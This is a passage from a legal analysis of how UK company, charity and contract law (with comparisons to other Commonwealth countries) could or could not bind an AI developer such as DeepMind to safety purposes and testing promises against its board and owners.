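DeepMind could not have converted directly into a guarantee company. Company Law Club's *Conversions* explains that there is no procedure for turning a company limited by shares into one limited by guarantee. DeepMind also could not have kept its shares and added guarantors, because no company has been able to become a guarantee company with a share capital since December 1980, according to Vistra's *Can I switch from a private company limited by shares*. Re-registering as unlimited first would not have worked either, because section 105 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets an unlimited company become limited only if it has not previously re-registered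 as unlimited.

The lawyers would instead have formed a new company and moved the business into it, with its staff, patents and debts. The new company would have been a separate legal person, so it would have had to renew or take over long-term contracts such as leases. This is a lot of work, but companies routinely reorganise this way when their owners want them to.

### Putting a purpose ahead of the shareholders

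DeepMind did not need to be a different kind of company just to have a purpose other than profit. Section 172(2) of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to pursue any purposes their company has besides its members' benefit. The Act's Explanatory Notes give charities and community interest companies as examples, but add that any company may have "unselfish" objectives that prevail over its members' "selfish" interests. According to LexBlog, clauses setting such purposes have long been common among charities and social enterprises.

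An AI developer limited by shares could therefore state in its articles that it exists to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity, and that this comes before returns to shareholders. Directors who held back a profitable model for two years could then say that they were pursuing the company's purpose, without having to argue that the delay would eventually make the shareholders richer.

It would do much less to restrain an incautious board. According to the Explanatory Notes, the directors judge in good faith what the company's purposes are and, if these are mixed, how far the other purposes displace the members' benefit. A director might sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if this company reaches advanced AI before its less careful rivals, and could then vote to skip a test and rely on the same clause.

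The members can also delete the clause. Under section 31 of the Act, reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them. A company that changes its objects must notify the registrar, who must record the change without assessing whether the new purpose is better than the old one. The change takes effect when it is recorded. Even if DeepMind had entrenched the clause, its sole owner could have removed it.

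### Making a regulator agree

Two British legal forms require someone outside the company to approve a change of purpose. The first is the community interest company, which Parliament created in 2004 for businesses that serve the public. It can have shares or be limited by guarantee. A reasonable person must be able to regard its activities as benefiting a community, which may be outside Britain. A regulator must approve any change to its objects, after checking that the company would still pass that test.

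Community interest companies also have an asset lock. The company must use its assets for the community, and in general it can transfer them for less than their full value only for that purpose or to another body with a similar lock, such as a charity. It cannot later become an ordinary company. An owner who took DeepMind's models out of a community interest company for a token price would therefore have broken the law.

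However, the asset lock protects only a company's property, and a company can release an untested model without giving away anything it owns. The regulator could object if the company stopped benefiting the community, but a laboratory that shortened its tests and kept publishing medical research would probably still count as benefiting the community.

A charitable company is subject to stricter rules. It is usually limited by guarantee, and its purposes must be exclusively charitable, such as advancing science or education for the public benefit. In England and Wales, the *Charities Act 2011* requires the Charity Commission's written consent before such a company changes its charitable purposes, and a change made without consent has no effect. The same rule covers changes to the articles that alter where the company's property goes when it closes, or that authorise a benefit to directors,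 members or people connected with them.

Since March 2024 the Charity Commission has had to consider three things before it consents to new purposes: what the company was originally for, whether the new purposes are reasonably close to the old ones, and whether they are suitable and effective in current conditions. A charity set up to test chatbots could probably get permission to test robots too, but would find it much harder to get permission to stop testing and sell chatbots. A good lock on a company's purposes needs someone with the authority to distinguish correcting them from abandoning them, and a charity comes closer to providing that than any other British legal form.

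It is also difficult to take property out of a charity. If a company stops being a charity by changing its articles, section 197 requires certain property to still be used for the old charitable purposes. This includes anything the company received without paying full value, anything it bought with that property, and income that had built up before the change. If donors had paid to train a model, the members could not expect to drop the charitable purposes and keep the model for themselves.

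Even so, the Commission's veto applies to purposes, not policies. If DeepMind's purpose had been to advance AI research for the public benefit, its directors could have repealed a safety framework without asking anyone. The founders could have written specific tests into the purposes, but the company would then have needed the Commission's permission to replace an outdated test, and the Commission has no special knowledge of dangerous AI capabilities.

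### When a member has to be loyal

The members of a charity also have less freedom in how they vote than the members of other companies. Ordinary shareholders may vote in their own interests, and Lady Arden confirmed in the UK Supreme Court's *Lehtimäki and others (Respondents) v Cooper (Appellant)* (2020) that the members of a company without shares may do the same. If DeepMind had become a guarantee company but not a charity, any members chosen by Alphabet could have voted for whatever suited Alphabet.

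*Lehtimäki* concerned the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charity limited by guarantee with more than $4 billion. Sir Christopher Hohn and Jamie Cooper founded it in 2002, and it became difficult to run when their marriage broke down. They agreed that Cooper would leave and that the foundation would grant $360 million to her new charity. Because the grant was connected with a director's departure, section 217 of the Companies Act required the members to approve it. Two of the three members, Hohn and Cooper, had conflicts of interest, so the decision fell to the third, Dr Marko Lehtimäki.

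The foundation's trustees, who were also its directors, asked the High Court to decide for them whether to make the grant. The judge approved it, although he accepted that a reasonable person could disagree. Lehtimäki did not consider himself bound to vote for it, so the judge ordered him to. The Court of Appeal cancelled the order because Lehtimäki had not threatened to breach any duty, but the Supreme Court restored it.

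The justices held that Lehtimäki was a fiduciary in his capacity as a member. He owed his duty to the charity's purposes, and on this resolution he could consider nothing else. They agreed to order him how to vote, but for different reasons. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, Lord Briggs said for a majority of three that a court's decision on what was best for the charity settled the question, so a member who voted the other way would breach his duty. Lady Arden thought that an honest member was entitled to his own view, but that the founders' quarrel threatened the charity so seriously that the court could make a rare exception. Lord Reed agreed to the order "with some reluctance". He found the Court of Appeal more persuasive and doubted that such facts would ever recur.

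If DeepMind had been a charity, this duty would have barred a member who worked for Alphabet from voting to give up the charity's purposes because Alphabet needed a product. The duty would also have been easier to enforce than directors' duties, which normally only the company can sue over. The Attorney General can take a charity's members to court, and so can certain other people with permission from the Charity Commission or a court.

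The order to vote is of limited use for protecting a safety policy. The court could make it because the trustees had handed their own decision to a judge, and a board that wanted to weaken a safety policy would be unlikely to do that. Until a court has ruled, a member who honestly and reasonably thinks a looser policy would serve the charity's purposes can vote for it. Lady Arden also said that the members' duty might not apply to every resolution, and the court left open how it applies to charities with a mass membership, such as the National Trust.

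Charitable status may also weaken another of the locks, an agreement between members on how to vote. The foundation's barrister asked whether a charity's members, if they were fiduciaries, could still make such an agreement, as the shareholders in *Russell* did. Lady Arden replied in general terms that a charity's constitution can shape its members' duties. She discussed an 1873 case in which the court saw nothing wrong with two subscribers to a charity agreeing to support each other's choice of beneficiary, but she distinguished that choice from a vote that controls the charity's assets. Members who promised years in advance to block any change to a safety article might therefore be giving up a judgment they owe to the charity, much as directors do when they fetter their discretion.

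### The price of protection

The company forms that are hardest to subvert are also the hardest to finance, because investors in a young technology company expect to profit if it succeeds, usually through a rise in the value of their shares.

| Form | Who must agree to a change of purpose | What investors can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Company limited by shares | Members with 75% of the votes, or more if the articles are entrenched | Dividends and any growth in the value of their shares |
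| Company limited by guarantee | Members with 75% of the votes, or more if the articles are entrenched | No shares, and a right to profits only for members |
| Community interest company | The members and the regulator | Capped dividends and no claim on surplus assets |
| Charitable company | The members and the Charity Commission | Interest on loans, but no share of profits |

A guarantee company's articles can let members share in its profits, so it need not be a non-profit. But Part 3 of the Companies Act, *A company's constitution*, voids any term that gives a non-member a share of the profits. A fund that wanted a return from DeepMind would have had to become a member, normally with a vote, and could not have sold its stake to another fund a few years later.

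A community interest company with shares can pay private investors dividends, but only up to 35% of its distributable profits in total. If the company closes, they get back at most what they paid for their shares, and any surplus goes to a charity or another body with an asset lock. These terms might suit a patient lender or a wealthy supporter. A venture capital fund would have little reason to invest, because it depends on a few very large gains to cover its losses on failed investments.

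A charity faces a more basic obstacle, because promising investors a large return can prevent a company from being a charity. Lady Arden cited a 1951 case about the Girls' Public Day School Trust, a company formed for charitable purposes. Its preference shareholders had valuable rights to its assets if it closed, and enough votes to close it, so its purposes were not exclusively charitable and it failed to establish that it was a charity.

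DeepMind was discussing sums that few donors could provide. Its plan called for $5 billion, more than the whole endowment of the foundation in *Lehtimäki*. Hoffman's pledge suggests that some rich people would have contributed for reasons other than profit, but it covered only a fifth of the $5 billion, and the 2018 term sheet mentioned three times that total.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by using two companies. An ordinary company sells shares to investors, who can still make a profit, while a separate charitable company holds the special share that protects the safety article. The charity's directors must use the share for the charity's purposes, so they could not properly agree to a weaker article in return for jobs at the developer. The Charity Commission would have to approve any change to those purposes. The charity would need a modest income, but not billions of pounds.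 This arrangement protects only what the share covers, and the developer's directors would still make every other decision.

### Google had to agree

British law would have allowed DeepMind to become a guarantee company, a community interest company or, with suitable purposes, a charity. Its founders and investors could have chosen any of these forms before the sale if enough of them had agreed, but after the sale only Google could make that choice.

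DeepMind's directors could not have got round this by setting up a new company and transferring the laboratory to it. Giving away a business worth billions against the wishes of its only shareholder would almost certainly have breached their duties, and Google could have dismissed them as soon as it found out. They had no right to outside investment either, since new investors would have needed shares that Google was free to refuse.

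They could, however, threaten to leave. Google had bought DeepMind largely for its researchers, and no contract can make researchers stay for ever. The $5 billion plan made that threat more believable, and may be one reason the talks continued for so long. But anyone who left would have lost access to DeepMind's patents, code and computers, which belonged to the company and so remained under Google's control.

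Google's objection about money was also reasonable from its point of view. The company had paid for the laboratory and for years of losses, and DeepMind was asking it to give up control of the results. A Google director who agreed would have had to explain what Google's shareholders got in return, perhaps a licence to use DeepMind's research or a better chance of keeping its staff.

Even if the deal had succeeded, DeepMind would have depended on whoever paid for its computing power. A laboratory with independent directors and a charitable purpose still has to consider the wishes of a funder that can stop paying next year. The $15 billion would have helped most if Google had been legally bound to pay it over a fixed period, whatever DeepMind decided about safety, because DeepMind could then have sued for the money.

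The founders might have done better to ask for less in 2014. Google could have bought every share except one, which an independent safety body would have held, with a right to veto changes to a short list of safety articles. That would not have required a new kind of company or $5 billion. Google might have refused, but the founders had a higher offer from Facebook at the time.

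## Can a board break its promise later, and who could stop it?

A contract or a veto protects a safety policy only if someone can enforce it after the board changes its mind. The directors of a British company can probably choose to break a contract without breaching their own duties, as long as they do it openly and honestly believe it is best for the company. The company would still face any resulting legal claims. The strength of a safety promise therefore depends largely on what a court would order the company to do and who can ask for that order.

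### A chairman who delayed a sale

The most recent guidance comes from *Saxon Woods v Costa*, which the UK Supreme Court decided on 14 July 2026. The case concerned Spring Media Investments, which owned a group that did creative work for fashion and luxury brands. Mark Loy, who had co-founded the business, held 22.33% through a company called Saxon Woods. The chairman, Francesco Costa, and other investors he had brought in owned about 78%, and those investors were content to leave decisions to him.

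In 2016 the company and all its shareholders agreed to work together in good faith towards selling the company by 31 December 2019. If they missed that date, the board had to hire an investment bank to arrange a sale. Loy testified that these terms were critical to his decision to sign, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Saxon Woods Investments Limited v Francesco Costa* (Edis, Snowden and Zacaroli, 2025).

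The board chose the investment bank Jefferies in November 2018 and put Costa in charge of dealing with it. Jefferies expected a deal to take about ten weeks from launch, but Costa believed the company would sell for more if it waited until at least 2020. Jefferies never learned of a deadline. When other directors suggested speaking to the bank themselves, Costa responded with threats. He assured them he was following the bank's advice. In September 2019, an investment firm wrote that it was interested in buying the company at a value of $110 million, but the company did not consider the approach in good faith. The deadline passed, the pandemic devastated the business, and no sale took place.

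In February 2024 a High Court judge held that the company had broken the agreement and that Costa was responsible. But the judge found no breach of section 172, the duty to promote the company's success, because Costa sincerely believed the investors would "thank me in the long run". The judge ordered Costa to buy Saxon Woods' shares only if a second trial showed that someone would have offered more than $75 million for the company, net of debt.

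The Court of Appeal removed that condition in June 2025 and ordered Costa to buy the shares at their value on 31 December 2019. It held that he had breached section 172 by deceiving the board, because good faith requires honesty by ordinary people's standards. It held that he had also breached the section by working against an agreement in which the company and all its members had defined what success meant.

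Costa lost again in the Supreme Court. Lord Briggs, with whom the other four justices agreed, held that section 172 requires directors to act as well as think in good faith. A director who disagrees with the board's plan must tell the other directors and may not secretly pursue a different one.

### Does a contract fix what is best for the company?

The Court of Appeal's second reason could have made safety promises much stronger. In *Section 172 "Good Faith" Duty*, written soon after the judgment, Cooke (2025) read it as suggesting that directors may breach their duty by making decisions that go against a shareholders' agreement. On that reading, if a developer and all its members had agreed to test every new model, a director who voted to skip a test could be in breach even after an open and honest debate.

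The Supreme Court was doubtful. Lord Briggs said that a contract to pursue a particular plan cannot "altogether close off" the directors' consideration of whether the company should change course, even if that means breaking the contract. Later events may require them to reconsider, and the decision is then a matter for their business judgment.

He did not overrule the Court of Appeal on this point. Costa had already lost on the first point, and his lawyers had argued the second without permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal's view therefore still stands, but a board that openly decided to break a shareholders' agreement could now quote five Supreme Court justices in its defence.

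The people who planned the 2006 Act seem to have shared that instinct. In 2000 they dropped a proposal for a separate duty of honesty, partly because nobody could predict whether it would stop a company from terminating a contract, which they considered "entirely proper in many cases". Terminating a contract does not always mean breaking it, but the passage shows that they did not want directors' duties to trap a company in a deal that had turned bad.

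Even the Court of Appeal's reasoning would not help an outsider. The agreement in *Saxon Woods* defined success because the company and every member had signed it. A group of hospitals that pays for a developer's models is a customer, so its contract cannot define success for the developer's members.

Lord Briggs's remarks are consistent with the Craven Cottage case, *Fulham v Cabra*, because they address a different question. In *Fulham*, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a promise still bound the people who had made it, and it refused to imply a term excusing directors when the promise conflicted with their duties. Lord Briggs was discussing whether directors wrong their own company by choosing to break its promise. A company can owe the hospitals damages for an untested release even though its directors acted properly when they voted for it.

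Section 172 would still require the directors to have regard to the company's relationships with customers and its reputation for high standards of business conduct, and a developer that breaks its safety promises may struggle to convince customers to believe the next one. The directors would also have to decide as a board. A chief executive who thought the tests pointless and secretly told the laboratory to skip half of them would be in much the same position as Costa. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Thinking Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) likewise stresses that he had concealed his actions from the board. A director who cares about safety is therefore entitled to hear about a planned breach and argue against it, but cannot stop a majority that disagrees.

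### What breaking the promise would cost

Breaking a contract is attractive only if the company can accept the consequences. A seller who refuses to hand over a warehouse gains little, because courts usually order sellers of land to complete the sale. But a company that breaks a safety promise may only have to pay damages, which could be small.

Damages normally put the claimant in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. In 1995 the House of Lords decided a case about a builder who had made a swimming pool shallower than the customer specified. The pool was still safe for diving, so the judges refused to award the cost of rebuilding it, more than £20,000, and left the customer with £2,500 for his lost enjoyment. Someone who sues over a missed safety test might likewise recover little if the model turns out to be harmless.

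In the earlier example, the developer promised the hospitals five years of testing for £50 million. At the end of the third year, it has a new model ready, and its directors expect to lose £30 million in sales if they wait for the laboratory's report. If they release the model untested, the hospitals might pay £400,000 to have someone else check it. The hospitals could claim that £400,000, but the developer would normally keep the £30 million gain. In a 2000 case about the memoirs of the spy George Blake, the House of Lords took away the profit from a breach of contract, but made clear that this was exceptional. A charity that had paid for testing but did not use the models might struggle to show any financial loss.

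The developer would lose more if the hospitals ended the contract. English law allows them to do so if the breach is serious enough or if the contract makes testing a condition, a term so important that any breach justifies ending the contract. The developer would then lose the last two years' payments, worth £20 million. With damages, the breach would cost it up to £20.4 million, which is still less than £30 million.

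The parties could change that calculation by agreeing in advance that the developer will pay £15 million for each model it releases untested. An agreed sum normally replaces ordinary damages, so a breach would cost up to £35 million, and the directors would have a financial reason to wait.

### How large can an agreed sum be?

Judges refuse to enforce an agreed sum for breach of contract if it is a penalty. The modern test comes from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). Mr Makdessi had sold control of the largest advertising group in the Middle East, and stood to lose later instalments of the price if he broke a promise not to compete with it. The court heard his case together with that of Mr Beavis, a driver whom ParkingEye had charged £85 for overstaying in a free car park, and upheld the terms in both.

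As CMS explains, a term is a penalty if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the other side has in performance. That interest can go beyond money. The In-House Lawyer's *The rule of penalties subjected* notes that ParkingEye did not own the car park and lost nothing directly when Mr Beavis overstayed. But it had an interest in making the parking scheme work, and according to Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, the charge for overstaying deterred commuters and funded the scheme.

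This is encouraging for safety contracts. Hospitals have a legitimate interest in not relying on untested models, and a charity set up to reduce AI risks has a legitimate interest in seeing the tests done, even if neither can put a price on that interest. Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015) also quotes the court's strong presumption that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate. A sum of £15 million in a £50 million contract would have a fair chance of being upheld. The hospitals would find it harder to defend £1 billion, or a clause that charged the same £15 million for a report delivered a day late.

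The penalty rule applies only to terms that take effect on a breach. A drafter might therefore give the developer a choice between testing a model and paying £15 million to release it untested. If a court accepted this as a real choice, the sum could not be a penalty. But paying would then give the developer the right to release the model untested, and the hospitals could not ask a judge to stop the release.

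A fixed sum can also become a weaker deterrent as the company grows. If waiting for the next report would cost the developer £100 million in sales, breaching the promise and paying £35 million would again be cheaper.

### When a court will order the company to keep its word

A court order to keep the promise would stop the company from breaking it and paying damages instead, but English judges treat such orders as exceptional. In the leading case, Argyll Stores decided in 1995 to close its Safeway supermarket in a Sheffield shopping centre, although its lease effectively obliged it to keep trading there (The Independent, *Law Report*, 1997). The Court of Appeal ordered Argyll to perform the lease, but the House of Lords reversed that decision.

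The case summary *Co-Operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores* gives several of the Lords' reasons. Argyll would have had to run the shop at a loss. The landlord might have returned to court repeatedly to complain about how Argyll ran it, and Argyll would have faced punishment for contempt if it fell short. *Co-Operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd* records that Lord Justice Millett, who had dissented in the Court of Appeal, linked the case to a much older dispute, in which the judge Sir Edward Coke had thought that people should be free to choose between keeping a promise and paying damages. Millett thought modern economic theory supported Coke.

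A promise to "maintain a leading safety team" would be hard to enforce, like the supermarket lease, because a judge would have to supervise the team for years. A promise to obtain a report from a named laboratory before release is easier to enforce. In *Argyll*, Lord Hoffmann distinguished orders to carry on an activity from orders to produce a result, because a court can check a result once.

The safest wording is a promise not to do something, because judges are much more willing to enforce a clear promise of that kind. In 2011 the Court of Appeal stopped the jockey Kieren Fallon from riding a horse in the Derby because he had promised the owner of a rival horse that he would not. The hospitals' contract should therefore bar the developer from releasing any new model until the laboratory has delivered its report.

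Small damages can even help a claimant who wants the court to enforce a promise. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a man had transferred his coal business to his nephew, who promised to pay the man's widow £5 a week after his death. The nephew stopped paying. The man's estate had lost nothing, so damages would have been trivial, and the House of Lords ordered the nephew to keep his promise. The hospitals could argue that a promised safety test is similar, because it mainly protects people outside the contract.

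Timing may be the greatest obstacle. The hospitals might learn of an untested release only days beforehand and need a temporary order to block it until trial. Judges normally require the applicant to promise to compensate the other side if the order turns out to have been wrong. If the delay could cost the developer £30 million, a large hospital group might take that risk, but a small charity could not. If the developer published the model for anyone to download before the judge ruled, no later order could recover all the copies.

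### The other side can let the company off

These remedies matter only if the hospitals want to use them. The hospitals may depend on the developer's models and so prefer not to sue. They can also agree to change the contract. If the developer offered them a £4 million discount on the last two years in exchange for dropping the tests, the promise would end without a breach, and the developer would save far more than the discount cost.

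The *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* offers a partial solution. It lets someone who has not signed a contract enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit that person and nothing shows the parties intended otherwise. The contract must identify the person by name, class or description. So the hospitals and the developer could give a safety charity its own right to enforce the testing clause, including by injunction.

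The Act also restricts the hospitals' power to release the developer. Once the charity has told the developer that it accepts the term, the hospitals and the developer need the charity's consent to cancel the term or change it in a way that alters the charity's right. The original contract can reserve a power to do this without the charity's consent, so the charity should read the contract before relying on the term. The charity could still choose to release the developer.

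A company cannot create the same right through its articles, because section 6 of the 1999 Act excludes them. If the articles name an outside charity as guardian of the safety policy, the charity cannot enforce the articles unless it becomes a member or signs a separate contract.

### What a member can enforce

Members have rights that outsiders lack, because section 33 of the *Companies Act 2006* makes the company's constitution bind the company and its members as if each had promised to observe it. In 1909 the House of Lords enforced articles that let either of two managing directors veto certain property deals. Mr Salmon, one of the two directors and also a shareholder, had used his veto, and the other shareholders tried to override it by a simple majority. The judges stopped them because ignoring the veto amounted to changing the articles without a special resolution.

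An independent safety body that holds a share could use the same argument against a board that planned to release a model without the test the articles required. It would not have to show that the release was bad for the company or that it had lost money. It is unclear how far members can go, because judges have sometimes treated a breach of the articles as an internal matter for the majority to settle. They have also refused to enforce rights that someone holds in a role other than member, as in 1876, when a solicitor failed to enforce an article that made him the company's lawyer. The drafter should therefore attach the right to insist on the tests to the safety body's share, alongside its veto over changes to the articles.

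A member can also complain of unfair prejudice under section 994, as Saxon Woods did. The prejudice need not be financial, and a breach of the articles or of a shareholders' agreement can make it unfair. The Court of Appeal held that Saxon Woods had suffered prejudice by losing the opportunity to try for a sale, whether or not a buyer would have appeared. A safety body could similarly argue that a missed test prejudiced it, even if the model would have passed.

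Section 996 then lets the judge make any order that seems fit. The Act's examples, listed by Edis and colleagues, include orders to do something, to stop doing something, or not to alter the articles without the court's permission. The judge can also make an order against the person behind the misconduct. Costa had to buy the shares although, as the UK Supreme Court's *Statement of Facts & Issues* notes, he was neither a shareholder nor a party to the agreement.

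A safety body would need to be careful which remedy it asked for. A buyout suited the petitioner, Saxon Woods, which wanted to sell, and the Court of Appeal could not think of another arrangement that would protect it from Costa. But if a judge ordered the developer's owners to buy the safety body's share, they would remove its veto for the price of one share.

Openness also affects the remedy. The Court of Appeal accepted that if Costa had caused the breach in good faith, it might have been right to limit Saxon Woods to what a contract claim would have produced. So a board that breaks a shareholders' agreement after an honest debate may face a much milder order than one that hides what it is doing.

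These cases are also slow. Saxon Woods filed its petition in April 2021, and the trial took 15 days in the autumn of 2023. The Supreme Court ruled more than five years after the case began, and the value of the shares still had to be settled. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

### Suing the directors on the company's behalf

If a company does not sue its directors for a breach of duty, sections 260 to 263 of the *Companies Act 2006* let a member ask a court for permission to sue on the company's behalf. This is called a derivative claim. The environmental charity ClientEarth tried this in 2023 against the oil company Shell's directors.

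Shell had set a target of becoming a net-zero energy business by 2050. ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares, argued that the directors' plan gave them no reasonable prospect of meeting that target, and that once they had adopted a climate strategy they had a duty to pursue it by adequate means. It asked the court to declare that they had breached their duties and to order them to adopt a proper strategy. Mr Justice Trower (2023), in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, dismissed the application on the papers in May and again after a hearing in July. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *ClientEarth v Board of Directors of Shell*.

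Adopting a strategy did not change the directors' duties, and this is the most important part of the ruling for AI developers. The directors still had to balance climate risk against everything else that affected Shell, and both the strategy and how to carry it out were for them to judge. On this reasoning, publishing a safety framework does not by itself give a developer's directors a duty to follow it. An honest mistake about the framework would not breach section 172, even if the mistake was unreasonable. Section 174 requires reasonable care, but the claimant would have to show that no reasonable board could have made the same choice.

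ClientEarth's evidence fell well short of that. It came mainly from one of the charity's own lawyers, who said he was not an expert in climate science or energy markets, and the judge gave his opinions very little weight. A member who challenged a developer's decision to drop a test would probably need independent experts on AI risk from the start. Those experts would have to explain why the board's balancing of risks and benefits was indefensible, which would be very difficult where experts disagree about what a test proves.

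Trower also found the order ClientEarth wanted too vague. He cited *Argyll* and said that a court would be most unlikely to order a company to adopt a strategy that complied with its directors' duties, since the parties could argue endlessly about what that meant. He saw no point in a bare declaration either, because members should express disapproval of directors by voting. A vote can work when the members want stricter policies, but it doesn't protect a minority whose majority owner wants to drop the policy.

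ClientEarth's small holding also counted against it. The judge inferred from its 27 shares that its real aim was to advance its own views on climate policy, and held that a claim is not in good faith if the member would not have brought it without such a motive. Shell's members had backed the strategy with 88.4% of the votes in 2021 and 80% in 2022, while the members who supported ClientEarth's claim held about 0.17% of the shares. A safety body with one share in an AI developer would be in a very similar position.

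A safety body asking for permission to sue for the company would have a better case if the directors had ignored a rule in the articles, such as a requirement to test a model. Section 171 requires directors to follow the constitution, so the judge would only have to decide whether the laboratory had tested the model, and would not have to weigh safety against profit. But when deciding whether to give permission, the court also considers whether the member could bring the claim in its own right. A safety body with a right under section 33 would therefore do better to enforce that right directly.

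### The public has no claim

Members of the public cannot sue a company for abandoning its safety policy, even if the policy's stated purpose is to protect them. They are not parties to the company's contracts, directors owe them no duty under the *Companies Act 2006*, and they cannot enforce the articles, bring a derivative claim or petition for unfair prejudice. People whom a model injures may be able to sue under other rules, such as negligence, but only after the harm that the policy was meant to prevent has happened.

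ClientEarth became a member by buying shares on the stock market. A private developer's shares are not sold there, and the default articles for private companies let the directors refuse to register anyone who acquires one. Regulators can sometimes act for the public if the developer is a charity or a community interest company, but no regulator enforces an ordinary company's articles or private contracts. Unless a statute requires the safety measure, a member of the public who learns that a developer is about to skip a promised test can only try to persuade someone else, who does have a claim, to pursue it.

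## How do Australia, Canada, India, Singapore and South Africa treat the same problem?

Australia, Canada, India, Singapore and South Africa all based their company law on British law, so making a promise that outlasts the people who made it raises the same two questions in each country. The first is whether directors may bind their future discretion by contract. Most of these countries still leave this largely to judges, while Canada has dealt with it by statute. The second is whether a company may put a rule in its constitution that its members cannot easily remove. Small differences in the wording of each country's statute determine who can remove such a rule.

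Suppose a company owns an old forest, and its founders want to stop anyone from ever selling it for building land. The board could sign a contract with a conservation trust, or the founders could put a ban on selling into the company's constitution. "Constitution" here means whatever document a country uses for a company's main rules.

### What directors may promise

Australia has no statutory equivalent of Britain's section 173, so its courts still start from *Thorby v Goldberg*, the Australian case that English judges followed in *Fulham*. Australian lawyers therefore do not face the British difficulty over promises made by the directors but not by the company. If the forest company's directors signed an undertaking in their own names as part of a larger deal with the trust, an Australian court would have a precedent for upholding it.

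In 2004, forty years after *Thorby*, a Queensland judgment listed it among authorities on two subjects to which it is relevant, directors' purposes (such as *Mills v Mills*) and when negotiations become a contract (such as *Masters v Cameron*). The citation does not extend the rule, however. A promise never to sell the forest, made for nothing in return, would probably be as doubtful in Australia as in England. A contract that the board signed mainly to defeat a takeover would also be open to challenge in both countries, since the Privy Council's leading decision on improper purposes was an appeal from New South Wales.

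In Singapore, section 157 of the Companies Act requires directors to act honestly and with reasonable diligence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Companies Act Revised on 6 May 2026 to Protect Shareholders* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the maximum penalty for breaching the section has increased. The section has no rule on promises about future decisions, so a judge would have to turn to case law. *Thorby* and *Fulham* do not bind Singapore's courts, though they would probably be persuasive.

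Section 166(3) of India's Companies Act 2013 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, as well as reasonable care, skill and diligence, but it does not include the British exceptions. A director who honours the forest contract while wishing to sell therefore has no exception to rely on. The best defence would be Justice Kitto's argument that the directors exercised their judgment when they approved the contract. A director who joined the board afterwards could not use that argument, but could still decide independently that the company is better off keeping its contracts.

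In South Africa, the safest place for limits on the board is the company's constitution, called its Memorandum of Incorporation. The board manages the business except where the Companies Act 2008 or the memorandum provides otherwise. Shareholders may make agreements with one another, but under section 15(7) any term that conflicts with the Act or the memorandum is void. Blumberg and Ntsewa (2025), in *Section 15(7) of the Companies Act, 2008*, explain that shareholders' agreements generally prevailed over the articles under the previous Act. Suppose every shareholder in the forest company agrees that the board may not sell land without their approval, but the memorandum expressly lets the board sell any asset. That term of the agreement is void. Section 15(7) does not cover a contract between the company and the trust. The directors' general duties determine whether they may sign one.

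### Canada moves the duty along with the power

Canadian judges used to distinguish firmly between what people could promise as shareholders and what they could promise as directors. In *Motherwell v Schoof* (1949), an Alberta court refused to let shareholders control by contract how directors would use their powers. In *Ringuet v Bergeron* (1960), the Supreme Court of Canada enforced an agreement between shareholders to vote together and elect one another to the board. The majority upheld the agreement because it concerned their votes as shareholders, and accepted that shareholders could not have bound the directors' judgment in the same way. This distinction is hard to apply when the same people are both the shareholders and the directors.

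Canada's federal company statute, the *Canada Business Corporations Act* (1985), now lets shareholders take away some or all of the directors' powers to manage the business if they all agree in writing (section 146, in Department of Justice Canada's June 2026 text). Outsiders can also be parties to the agreement. A sole shareholder can remove those powers with a written declaration. Canadian companies may also incorporate under provincial law, and some provinces have their own versions of this rule.

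Whoever receives the power under such an agreement also takes on the directors' rights, duties and liabilities, and the directors lose them to the same extent. The liabilities include personal liability for some unpaid wages under section 119. The board remains in office, as a parliamentary research paper published by the Government of Canada pointed out, but it may have little left to decide.

Under subsection (6), nothing in the section prevents shareholders from fettering their discretion when they use powers they have taken from the directors. If the forest company has three shareholders, they can transfer the decision on any sale to themselves and promise one another to refuse every offer for fifty years. They would still have their other duties, so if the company were close to bankruptcy and selling a few acres would save it, a shareholder who refused might have to justify the refusal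 as a director would.

An earlier version of the section placed a director's duties on any shareholder who was a party to the agreement. A Government of Canada (1996) discussion paper asked whether such shareholders also had the duties that judges had developed outside the Act. The current text, adopted in 2001, settles this by covering duties "whether they arise under this Act or otherwise". The current text also applies to any party who receives the power, which could include the conservation trust. The trust might hesitate to accept the power, because it would owe a director's duties to a company it did not own and, since subsection (6) mentions only shareholders, might not share their freedom to decide in advance.

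The section is less clear if the agreement bans a sale without giving anyone else the power to decide on one. The directors could argue that they no longer have the power and so have no duty to consider offers. But the section relieves directors of their duties while transferring those duties to someone else, and a court might be reluctant to leave no one responsible for the decision. Naming a person who may approve an exception would avoid the problem.

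These agreements survive a sale of shares better than British ones, because anyone who buys shares covered by a unanimous agreement automatically becomes a party to it. A buyer who had no notice of the agreement can cancel the purchase within 30 days of learning about it. A rival that bought every share in the forest company would therefore take over the shareholders' promises, but it could release itself from those the old shareholders had made only to one another, since it would be the only party. If the trust had also signed, the rival would normally need the trust's consent to end the agreement.

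Every shareholder has to agree, which three founders can do quickly but thousands of investors almost certainly cannot. A company with that many investors could instead use its articles, which under Canadian federal law can require more than the usual two-thirds of votes for a change.

### Higher votes and outside consent

In Australia, a company changes its constitution by special resolution. According to *Adopt or change a company constitution*, guidance from ASIC, the companies regulator, this requires 75% support at a meeting held on at least three or four weeks' notice. Section 136(3) of the *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII, 2001) allows the constitution to add a further requirement, and the resolution has no effect until the company meets it. The wording looks broad enough to cover a 95% vote or the conservation trust's written consent.

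Section 136(4) also makes a further requirement apply to its own amendment or repeal, unless the constitution provides otherwise. A British drafter has to write this protection into the articles, for example by stating that a 90% threshold can be changed only by a 90% vote.

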